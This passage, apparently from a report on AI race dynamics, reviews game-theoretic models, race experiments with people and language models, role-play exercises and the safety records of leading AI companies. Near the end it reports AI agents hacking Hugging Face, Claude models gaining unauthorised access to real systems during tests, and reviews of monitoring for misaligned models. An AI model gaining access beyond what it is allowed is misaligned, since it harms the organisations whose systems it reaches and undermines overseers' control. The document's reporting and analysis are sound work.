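Gan's model, introduced earlier, compares racing with a rule that binds every laboratory. It covers the period from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the three laboratories race, they spend half their computing power on capability, get through this period in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a rule held capability spending to the share of computing power that is best for all three together, 0.06%, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 6%, or 4.1% if each laboratory also had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety.

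Such a tiny share can eventually finish the job because the model assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever the laboratories do. After 69 months, they have almost 3,000 times as much as at the start. If a slowdown in research also slowed the construction of data centres, finishing under the same rule would take much longer.

Two forces push the laboratories away from the best common pace. First, the laboratories compete for commercial leadership, which is worth half of the industry's value in the model. A laboratory that arrives a year before a rival is 2.5 times as likely as that rival to win it. Second, each laboratory counts only a third of the danger its speed creates, because a catastrophe would destroy all three. Gan removes these forces one at a time.

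| What drives the laboratories | Share spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and unshared cost of risk | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Unshared cost of risk only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing it second, when each laboratory already counts all the danger it creates, closes the remaining 39%, and the average of the two figures is 65%. The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A laboratory that counts only a third of the danger will accept three times as much of it for any private gain, including a better chance at the prize.

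A common rule that could delay the finish by only 12 months would do much less. The best such rule still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe. One laboratory acting alone would achieve even less. If it adopts the 0.06% share, its two rivals cut their shares only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve. For the same reason, the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which lets each company choose its own speed, does not slow the race in this model.

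Open publication works better than restraint by one laboratory alone. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead by hurrying. Each laboratory's research would also advance the whole industry, and that laboratory would bear the full danger as well as the full benefit of going faster. In the model, all three then slow to the pace of the common rule. Real companies publish late and keep some work private, which would restore the race. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals and newcomers, who could use the published research without slowing down. That omission seems serious because open publication would give them the leaders' whole advantage.

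Gan's illustrative inputs come partly from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that three laboratories choose the assumed 50%. The large share of the gap attributed to the contest is therefore partly a result of these assumptions. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the contest accounts on average for 44% of the gap, and the common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%.

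The benefit of waiting depends even more on how quickly safety research reduces the danger. Gan assumes that each year of research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. McAleese guesses that the reduction is about one percentage point a year, which would make a five-year delay far less valuable. If safety research achieved nothing, laboratories would not slow down, whether they were racing or under a common rule, because delay would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems.

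### Whether a worse catastrophe stops anyone

In the models above, restraint eventually becomes the better choice as the danger grows. Tan (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. The paper, which first appeared in December 2025, studies the moment when two rivals could deploy AGI and the first to deploy it takes everything.

Let V be the value of the AI, I the cost of deploying it, D the cost of ruin to each side and p the chance that the AI is safe. The leader gets pV − (1 − p)D − I. The follower gets −(1 − p)D, since it suffers from the leader's failure and shares none of its success. The cost of ruin is the same in both expressions, so it disappears from the comparison, and leading is better than following whenever

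V > I/p.

Leading is better than a world in which nobody deploys only when

V > (I + (1 − p)D)/p.

If p is 80%, I is 1 and D is 100, each side would rather lead than follow once V exceeds 1.25, but deployment has a positive expected value only when V exceeds 26.25. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region. If D rises to 1,000, the region runs from 1.25 to about 251. A nuclear stand-off is different because a side that waits normally survives, so the full harm of war is a reason not to strike first.

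A developer that thinks its AI is safer than its rival's has an extra incentive to hurry, equal to D times the difference in safety. If D is 100 and the developer puts its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 70%, the extra incentive is 10. That exceeds the cost of deployment, so the developer would deploy first even if the AI had no value. This is the original argument for racing to build Friendly AI, and in this form it gets stronger the more a developer fears extinction.

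Tan concludes that even a limited disaster would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. Verification would calm the rivals while both were far from the goal, but a side that learned its rival was about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system. Sharing the prize would help more. In the example, the loser's share would have to reach about 49% of the AI's value before the leader would wait as long as is best for the two sides together. The other remedy is to make developers deposit money that they lose if they deploy without a safety certificate. Removing the suicide region completely would require a deposit twice as large as the loss from ruin. Tan acknowledges that nobody could pay that much, but a smaller deposit would narrow the region.

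The cost of ruin cancels because Tan compares leading with following a rival who deploys anyway. This comparison is the right-hand column of the earlier tables, where a worse catastrophe was never a reason to hold back. In the suicide region, both sides get zero if they both wait, and a side that deploys while its rival waits gets less than zero. Under Tan's payoffs, then, neither side gains by deploying while the other waits, so the suicide region looks like a trust dilemma.

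The wait might still not last. If both sides expect the AI to become valuable enough to deploy some day, each expects a rush on that day and would like to deploy just before it. The other can foresee this and move earlier still, until they are deploying well inside the suicide region. Restraint is more likely to last if the rivals expect that ruin will always outweigh the prize, or if they can detect preparations and respond before anyone deploys.

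### When a moratorium serves a country's own interest

In a May 2026 paper, Roussel and colleagues model a race in which both countries can pause. A country that races has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence if it finishes first. A country that pauses takes full precautions, which slow it down, but it can still win. A safe victory is worth 1, and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is how much more the winner gets than the loser. If the winner loses control, both countries suffer a loss of C, which can be larger than 1.

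For two equally capable countries, the paper's formulas give the following thresholds.

| Conditions | A mutual pause is stable when C is above | Pausing is best whatever the rival does when C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little luck | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more luck | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage (W = 0.7), little luck | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, both countries race if they think the harm from losing control would be less than 1.6 times the value of winning. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a trust dilemma, and above 8.9 each would pause even if the other did not. As in the earlier models, more luck and a smaller winner's advantage both favour caution.

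A gap in capability makes a joint pause harder. If one country is far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning when both take the same precautions, it would pause alone once C passed about 1.4. The weaker country would keep racing until C reached about 3.6, because skipping precautions is its best chance of catching up. A leader that is willing to stop may therefore have to offer its rival something in return for stopping too.

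Whether rivals slow down depends on how much harm governments believe a loss of control would do, and Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived harm, C, is rising. They point to public statements by researchers, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the safety institutes that several governments then set up. None of these required a government to give up an advantage, so they are weak evidence that C has passed any particular threshold. Roussel and colleagues conclude that competition still dominates.

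A "moratorium" in this model is a delay long enough to make superintelligence completely safe. When both countries pause, one of them still builds it, with no risk of losing control. A pause that made the technology only partly safe, or one that never ended, would be worth less to both countries and would require a higher C.

Roussel and colleagues disagree with Tan mainly because they make different assumptions about the country that waits. In Tan's model, that country becomes the follower and cannot affect whether the leader's AI is safe. In the moratorium model, a country that pauses while an equally capable rival races still has an 18% chance of finishing first with a safe system. Its restraint lowers the overall risk, so the cost of catastrophe does not cancel out when it compares pausing with racing. Under the conditions in the top row, a limited disaster that persuaded both governments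 to raise C from 1 to 3 would turn a certain race into a trust dilemma in the moratorium model, whereas Tan expects such a disaster to change nothing.

They also differ over what a country expects its rival to do. Under the same conditions, a country should pause only if it is at least 79% sure that its rival will when C is 2, or about 20% sure when C is 5. Tan in effect sets the probability that the rival will pause to zero by treating its acceleration as already under way. That may be realistic in the last weeks before deployment, when each side has a nearly finished system and little time to respond to the other. It is less convincing several years earlier, when a country that sees its rival break a pause can still resume its own work.

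## How people and language models behave in experimental races

Game theory can show what developers would do if they understood their interests and acted on them. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied what people actually do by pairing strangers online and putting each in charge of a company racing for "technological supremacy".

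### The rules

In each round, both players choose at the same time between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moves a player's company forward one step, and an unsafe choice moves it one and a half. Unsafe development also pays more in every round, whatever the rival does. Two safe players earn 1 unit each, and two unsafe players earn 2 each. If they choose differently, the unsafe player earns 2.4 and the safe player 0.6.

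The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round has a 20% chance of being the last, so the average race lasts nine rounds. Whoever has taken the most steps wins a prize of 100 units, and tied players split it.

Only the winner, or both players if they tie, can then suffer a setback, which wipes out everything that player earned in the race. The chance of a setback is a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player chose the unsafe option. If the maximum is 60%, a winner who chose the unsafe option in half the rounds has a 30% chance of losing everything. The loser keeps its earnings from the rounds, however often it chose the unsafe option.

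Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Each received £2 for taking part and could earn up to £5 more. The prize was worth £2. Players saw each other's past choices but could not talk or make agreements.

### What people did

The experiment used three levels of maximum risk. The table gives the share of unsafe choices from the second round on, for the 338 players in the main analysis. It also gives the average earnings, calculated from the rules, of a player who follows one plan for the whole race.

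| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 55.8% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 56.4% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

When the maximum risk was 10%, players had little reason to play safe, since two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones. At 60% and 90%, the choice between safe and unsafe play is a trust dilemma, in which playing safe is a player's best choice only if the other player does the same. People still chose unsafe more than half the time at these risk levels, although they would have earned far more if both had played safe.

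They may have been acting sensibly. In a nine-round race against a rival who is always safe, a single unsafe choice is enough to win. Even at the highest maximum risk, it adds only a 10% chance of a setback and raises average earnings from 59 to about 99. The game therefore rewards occasional unsafe choices much more than constant ones, and a player who suspects that a rival will make one has a reason to do so first.

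Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. They also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe choices, and it did not. They added the 10% version later. Its higher share of unsafe choices is hard to interpret because the three versions ran on different dates with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69% of the players at 10% and 23% at 60%. The differences between the risk levels were not statistically significant after accounting for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk.

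People tended to copy their rivals, which was the clearest pattern, though it came from unplanned analyses. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had just made one, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. People might behave this way in a trust dilemma, but players also copy one another in experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result was barely significant, and only when the analysis controlled for each player's first choice. In a simpler analysis that assumed position mattered equally in every situation, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe. Unsafe choices also put people ahead, so the leaders include many players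 who were reckless from the start. This makes the effect of being ahead hard to separate from the effect of earlier habits, and Fernández Domingos and Han caution against treating these associations as causal.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much competition added to unsafe behaviour. Some people might have taken the same risks alone, since unsafe development paid more in every round. A version with one player trying to reach a target would help to measure the effect of competition.

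The players also risked only their own money. At the highest maximum risk, a player can even do better by losing than by tying. A player who opens with a safe choice and then copies a rival who is always unsafe finishes half a step behind and keeps about 17 units for certain. Matching the rival from the first round would produce a tie worth about 7 units on average. Losing a race to build superintelligence would not protect the loser in this way, so the experiment provides little evidence about the shared danger in the Armstrong model.

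Real developers also differ from these players because they do not know the odds of disaster, can talk to one another, and have reputations and regulators to consider. Company leaders have far more than £2 at stake, though it isn't clear whether that would make them more careful or more determined to win. The tendency to copy a rival is the result most likely to apply to real developers, because people show it in so many other games.

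### The same race with language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues put language models into the same game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026). Their main comparison with people used seven models: GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano from OpenAI, three of Google's Gemini Flash models, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each played against a copy of itself. Most were small and cheap, and none was its maker's strongest by the end of the year, although the paper's full title calls them "frontier" models.

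Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Sonnet 5, 33% for Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. The rate was 56% for people and between 73% and 83% for the Gemini models. Results at each level of risk are also available for five of the models, from 20 players per level. The human figures here again leave out the first round.

| Maximum risk | People | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
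|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 83.8% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 60% | 55.8% | 80.1% | 72.3% | 70.8% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
| 90% | 56.4% | 69.9% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

The "extreme policies" in the title are narrow and often rigid ways of playing, not necessarily reckless ones. GPT-5-nano nearly always played safe, even when the risk was so low that caution gained it nothing. Opus 5 played unsafely in almost every round at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest. At every level of risk, people ranged from those who almost always played safe to those who almost never did.

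Pham and colleagues compared whole sequences of moves by using an algorithm to group the first five rounds of 760 players into common patterns. It found eleven, and people used all of them. GPT-5-nano followed just three mostly safe patterns in 95% of its games. GPT-5.4-nano had almost the same average as people, but about half of its games fit none of the patterns. An average close to the human one is therefore poor evidence that a language model can stand in for people in such experiments.

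Always playing safe or always playing unsafe can be a good policy, depending on the risk. Two players who are always unsafe earn slightly more than two who are always safe when the risk is lowest, and far less when it is highest. Opus 5's behaviour matches the better policy in both cases. But a model playing against its own copy can trust its rival unusually easily, because the rival is likely to reason the same way. The human players did not have that advantage, and neither would two companies using different AI systems.

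The language models also varied in how they responded to a rival. In a statistical analysis of what predicted each unsafe choice, the rival's last move carried 48% of the weight for people, 51% for Sonnet 5 and 4% for GPT-5-nano. The strongest predictor for GPT-5-nano was the gap between the players. The analysis does not show how a model arrived at its choices.

Instructions had an even larger effect. Pham and colleagues gave some models one of six descriptions of their company's executive, ranging from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Switching from the most cautious description to the least cautious raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company that delegated such decisions to an AI could therefore greatly change the system's behaviour by changing one sentence.

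### Races with more than two companies

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, using only the two OpenAI models.

| Companies in the race | Unsafe choices by GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices by GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| Four | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| Five | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with the number of companies, although the Armstrong model might lead one to expect that they would. But this is a poor test of that model, because the payoffs changed as well. The companies share a fixed benefit each round, so if all of them play safe, each gains 0.33 units when there are three companies and loses 0.2 when there are five. The instructions also became longer, and there were only ten races for each combination of language model, risk level and number of companies.

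GPT-5-nano did seem to take more risks when it was behind. With no description of an executive, it chose unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33% when it was alone in last place. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 84% and 87%. When GPT-5-nano was told to be bold, it instead took more risks when it was leading. Pham and colleagues suspect the same problem of cause and effect as in the human data, because a player who often chooses unsafe tends to end up in front.

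More basically, a language model may not understand the race it is in. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside their main group of seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected earnings correctly 17% of the time. When they presented the same game through different stories, the share of its choices that were unsafe ranged from zero to about a third. Larger models may understand the game much better, but a sensible-looking sequence of moves isn't enough to show that they do.

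### Role-playing the race

Unlike these experiments, role-play exercises have no fixed payoffs, and players can negotiate, threaten and change their plans. The best-known is Intelligence Rising, which academics have been developing since 2019. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes an early version after 30 events. The game was meant to explore possible futures, but also to educate people and encourage shared visions of beneficial AI, so it was not purely an experiment.

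*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), a game usually has four teams, which represent governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The teams play at a table with cards and dice for four or five hours.

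The facilitators found that a race between the companies "generally emerges". Companies stress safety when they talk to governments but often give it low priority internally. Governments that believe they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative AI. In the online experiment, a player who fell behind could only speed up or accept defeat.

"Generally" is the facilitators' judgement of a recurring pattern, so it gives no rate of racing to compare with the 56% in the online game. The games also differ from one another, and the players either choose to spend an afternoon on AI strategy or have an employer who wants them to. They may know more than online volunteers about how governments and companies work, but they may also have read the same warnings about AI races and act them out.

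Ross Gruetzemacher, the game's co-creator, told Axios that whether players cooperate depends heavily on who holds power in the United States. Even under a government with little interest in safety, players sometimes prioritize it if they can present it as part of national security.

Two games from a different series of exercises on the future of AI support the same conclusion. In one, an unusually competent American government that was unusually worried about AI led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. The AIs won easily in the other game, where China had those qualities instead. Even partners such as Brazil would not back China's proposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States, and China had little to offer an American leader who was willing to accept the risk. China also had little time to bargain, because the game began about nine months before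 superintelligence. One of the people involved thought China could have pushed harder for a deal early on.

The first game's scenario specified that the American government wanted a pause. The contrast therefore suggests who would need to want an agreement for it to succeed, but not how likely they are to want one. Two games are also too few to rule out luck or differences between the players.

The opening assumptions matter just as much in the exercise based on *AI 2027* that *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes. One person represented everyone working on AI safety, and the writer played a rogue AI. Because the players started from the premise that AI would improve itself to superhuman level by the end of 2027, the exercise could test how they would respond to such rapid progress, but not whether it was likely.

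*Infinite Potential*, by the American policy research organisation RAND, describes an exercise in which participants were uncertain about the other side's progress. In the scenario, China has a large national AI programme and an American company asks its government for support. Participants had to judge whether the claims about AI capabilities behind the programme and the request were true. They often favoured more investment, but they also wanted the government to become better at understanding advanced AI at home and abroad. Players in the online experiment did not have this uncertainty, because the screen showed them their rival's exact position after every round.

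## Companies founded to win the race safely

Every player in these games was given a company already in the race, but real founders first had to decide whether to enter it. People who feared powerful AI started three of the leading developers, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They thought others would build it anyway, and they wanted careful people to be among the leaders. This is the old argument for building Friendly AI first, except that the builders are companies with investors and products rather than a small team of theorists.

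The argument assumes that the race would go on without the company, that the company is more careful than its rivals, that its presence improves their behaviour more than it speeds them up, and that it will stop when continuing becomes too dangerous.

### What the founders said

DeepMind's reasoning is known mostly from its founders' remarks. Legg had already concluded in 2008 that theorists who insisted on solving Friendliness first would lose to someone else. His co-founder Demis Hassabis has said he always imagined that, as developers got close to superintelligence, the best thing might be to stop improving the systems' performance and analyse them "down to minute detail", with help from the world's best mathematicians. That plan works only if the developer's lead is longer than the pause. The plan was more plausible in 2010, when few others were trying to build AGI.

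Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and OpenAI's founders did not want Google to have the resulting lead in AI. In a May 2015 email that later came out in court, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first".

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it had to build AI itself to influence how AGI affected society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It also made an unusual promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

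In the Armstrong model's terms, two teams would merge just as one came close to winning, leaving fewer teams and less enmity. But OpenAI kept the right to decide whether a rival shared its values, cared enough about safety and was likely to succeed. The promise also covers only a rival that is ahead, so two companies that were level could each say that the condition had not been met.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gave a different reason for being at the frontier, which was that safety researchers need the most capable models to work on. Some dangers may appear only in systems near human level, some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers have to see how well each method works as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will probably have to come from experiments on them. Anthropic admitted that research meant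 to make AI safe could also bring dangerous AI sooner.

A company can do this kind of research from third place, a few months behind the leader. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also made a more ambitious argument, which he calls the "race to the top". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints an October 2026 reply in which Amodei says that a company can raise the standard for the whole industry by showing how to build AI responsibly, and that this works far better if the company is at the frontier. He was answering Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, who had listed actions by Anthropic that seemed to contradict its warnings, including its comment after the White House accord of September 2026 that "you can't do safety from second place".

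### Whether the race would have happened anyway

Critics say that people worried about AI started the companies that made it dangerous. The order in which the companies were founded gives this criticism some support. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google's ownership of the leading laboratory, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company more focused on safety. Both companies were founded on the argument that others would be at the frontier anyway, and by 2021 those others included the two companies themselves.

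The founders also made discoveries that the race depended on. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* credits members of its founding team with working out scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more computing power and data, and with leading the training of GPT-3. These results gave every company a reason to expect that spending more money would produce a better AI.

The usual reply is that somebody else would soon have made these discoveries. The Google researchers who published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017 were working on translation rather than superintelligence. Without safety-minded founders, the leading company might have been Facebook, whose head, Mark Zuckerberg, had called doomsday talk about AI "pretty irresponsible".

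This is a convincing argument that the race would have happened anyway, but not that it would have happened as soon. Suppose the founders brought it forward by four years. If McAleese is right that each year of research lowers the risk by about one percentage point, losing those years raised the risk by about four points, and a more careful winner could offset that. If each year cuts the risk by almost two-thirds, as Gan assumes, hardly any difference between companies could offset the loss. Anthropic can answer that research would have achieved much less in those years without large models, which is the reason it gives for building them.

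Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that the leaders of these companies were warning about AI's dangers before they had AI companies, and in some cases before there was an industry. This is good evidence against the view of some cynics that the founders never believed in the danger and warn about it to sell products or to get rules that keep out competitors. It suggests the leaders are sincere, but has little bearing on whether they were right to enter the race.

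### Whether the careful company is safer

It is hard to rank the companies by the incidents of 2026. In July, hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet.

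Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and later found the fourth in transcripts that search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million found no others as bad. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August to join METR, writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that Anthropic avoided anything as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck.

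Anthropic has also admitted to mistakes in its own safety work. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, notes that the company raised its risk rating for misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in the classifiers that screen for chemical and biological dangers. Another commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and a production training run that directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour. Counting known mistakes is a poor way to compare companies, because one that publishes its failures will look worse than one that doesn't.

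Outsiders have checked Anthropic's conclusions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) gave METR's view of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

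This is a poor result for a company whose purpose is to be safer than the others. Any developer with equally limited models would get the same protection, and it will disappear as the models improve.

METR published two further studies in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk through automated research, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more private information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the details "could accelerate other AI developers". The explanation is reasonable, but without that evidence readers have to take METR's word for much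 of the conclusion.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not independent enough to be one. Some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and METR works in a shared research centre that also hosts AI lab staff. A financial auditor with such ties would normally have to give up the audit. Anthropic can also withdraw its cooperation with METR at any time.

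The terms have improved since then. For the October review, METR's staff saw only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, with no company veto over their risk analysis, the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. The change reduces secrecy more than it reduces METR's dependence on Anthropic, which still decides whether the evaluators may stay.

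METR's critical findings are some evidence that it does not automatically approve what it reviews. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and it expected the company to revise the public version. But METR was checking Anthropic's claims about itself, so its reviews do not establish that Anthropic is safer than OpenAI or Google.

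### Spending, testing time and escape clauses

Comparing the shares of staff and computing power that go to safety would be more direct, but no leading company regularly publishes them. The best-known figure comes from OpenAI's promise in July 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on how to align superintelligence. OpenAI broke up the team in May 2024, after both its leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

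Even if a company reported its safety spending honestly, the figure would depend on what it counted as safety work. Anthropic has a category called "alignment capabilities", meaning research that makes models more helpful, honest and harmless. This category includes training models on human ratings of their answers, which also helped turn language models into products people would pay for. By counting that work, a company could double its reported safety budget without adding staff.

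Figures for testing time are almost as scarce. OpenAI said in 2023 that it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer after training it. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days, along with Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks and its answers to a questionnaire. The first figure covers OpenAI's whole effort and the second covers a single outside tester, so they are not evidence that testing has become shorter.

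An outside evaluator may be able to learn little about a model before its release. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. It concluded that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. More testing time would have helped only if METR had also had harder tasks.

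Companies have also written down what they might do if a rival is less careful. Under the April 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, say publicly that it is relaxing the requirements, and judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic might similarly lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a danger threshold without proper ones, because this would add little to the total risk. Anthropic would then press the American government to regulate.

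Such a clause makes sense if one reckless company has already created nearly all the danger, but less sense if each company's AI can fail in its own way, because a second careless company can then nearly double the danger. It also lets the least careful developer lower everyone's standards, much as in Polborn's 2025 model.

According to Calvin, the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2026, drops the company's commitment to slow or stop on its own when it cannot give enough assurance about the risk. Calvin also objects that a second, weaker framework has no binding rules about models used only inside the company. Amodei defends both changes as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic now publishes a *Frontier Safety Roadmap* with goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Outsiders can learn from it what to expect, but Anthropic can miss a goal and still continue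 its work.

### Whether its presence improves the others

A careful newcomer can affect the outcome by winning or by changing what its rivals do. Suppose that without the newcomer, the first AI would have a 40% chance of being safe. The newcomer has a one-in-three chance of finishing first, and its AI has a 60% chance of being safe. The formula used earlier, qp + (1 − q)r, gives these results.

| What happens | Newcomer's AI is safe | Rivals' AI is safe | Good outcome |
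|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer stays out | | 40% | 40% |
| It enters and rivals do not react | 60% | 40% | 47% |
| It enters and rivals copy its methods | 60% | 50% | 53% |
| It enters and rivals hurry | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| It enters and everyone hurries | 40% | 30% | 33% |

If the extra competition lowers the rivals' safety by ten percentage points, it cancels the newcomer's contribution. If the newcomer also has to hurry, its entry leaves the world worse off.

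There is some evidence that AI companies copy each other's safety practices. Anthropic published a policy linking safeguards to its models' abilities in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the danger from misaligned models that Anthropic had already released. Anthropic published it in October 2025 with an independent review by METR. Four months later, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined the pilot exercise for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the danger from AI agents working inside the companies. This order fits a race to the top, but it would also fit pressure from governments or the companies' own staff, and weaker policies can spread in the same way as stronger ones.

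Laws change competitors' behavior more reliably than example does, because competitors have to obey them. Amodei says that Anthropic played a key part in passing California's SB 53 when supporting AI regulation was politically risky, and that it argued for a stronger bill. He also lists expensive choices, such as strict safeguards against biological weapons, that competitors can ignore. Calvin worries that the same influence can also be used to weaken regulation. Anthropic shared with Congress a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law, and Amodei concedes that the company could have handled this better.

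The evidence that Anthropic has sped up the race is mostly that its own position changed. It trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the commercial rush began anyway. The episode supports Anthropic's belief that others would go ahead and suggests that one company's restraint achieves little.

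In 2023 a commenter on *Anthropic's core views on AI safety* reported hearing from an employee that the company wanted to be near the front but not at it, to avoid speeding up the race. The commenter already feared that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing each other. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, later wrote in *The Checklist* that staying close to the frontier was "perhaps our top priority", within limits set by safety. By late October 2026 Anthropic had the top-ranked model. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier.

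Calvin's list includes deals for $500 billion of computing power, a team designing chips, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei answers that this is ordinary business and began before he called for a slowdown. He is probably right, but that does not help his larger argument. The ordinary business of a frontier company is to build more capable AI, and a company that believes it can work on safety only while it leads has to keep doing so.

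### Whether it will stop

The companies have shown that they can pause for short periods. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused parts of the development of its next model, Astra, after tests found large advances in coding and hacking, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). X-Risk Daily also reported that, eleven days later, OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, because the Hugging Face attack had surprised it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Amodei counts a delay to Mythos among Anthropic's sacrifices.

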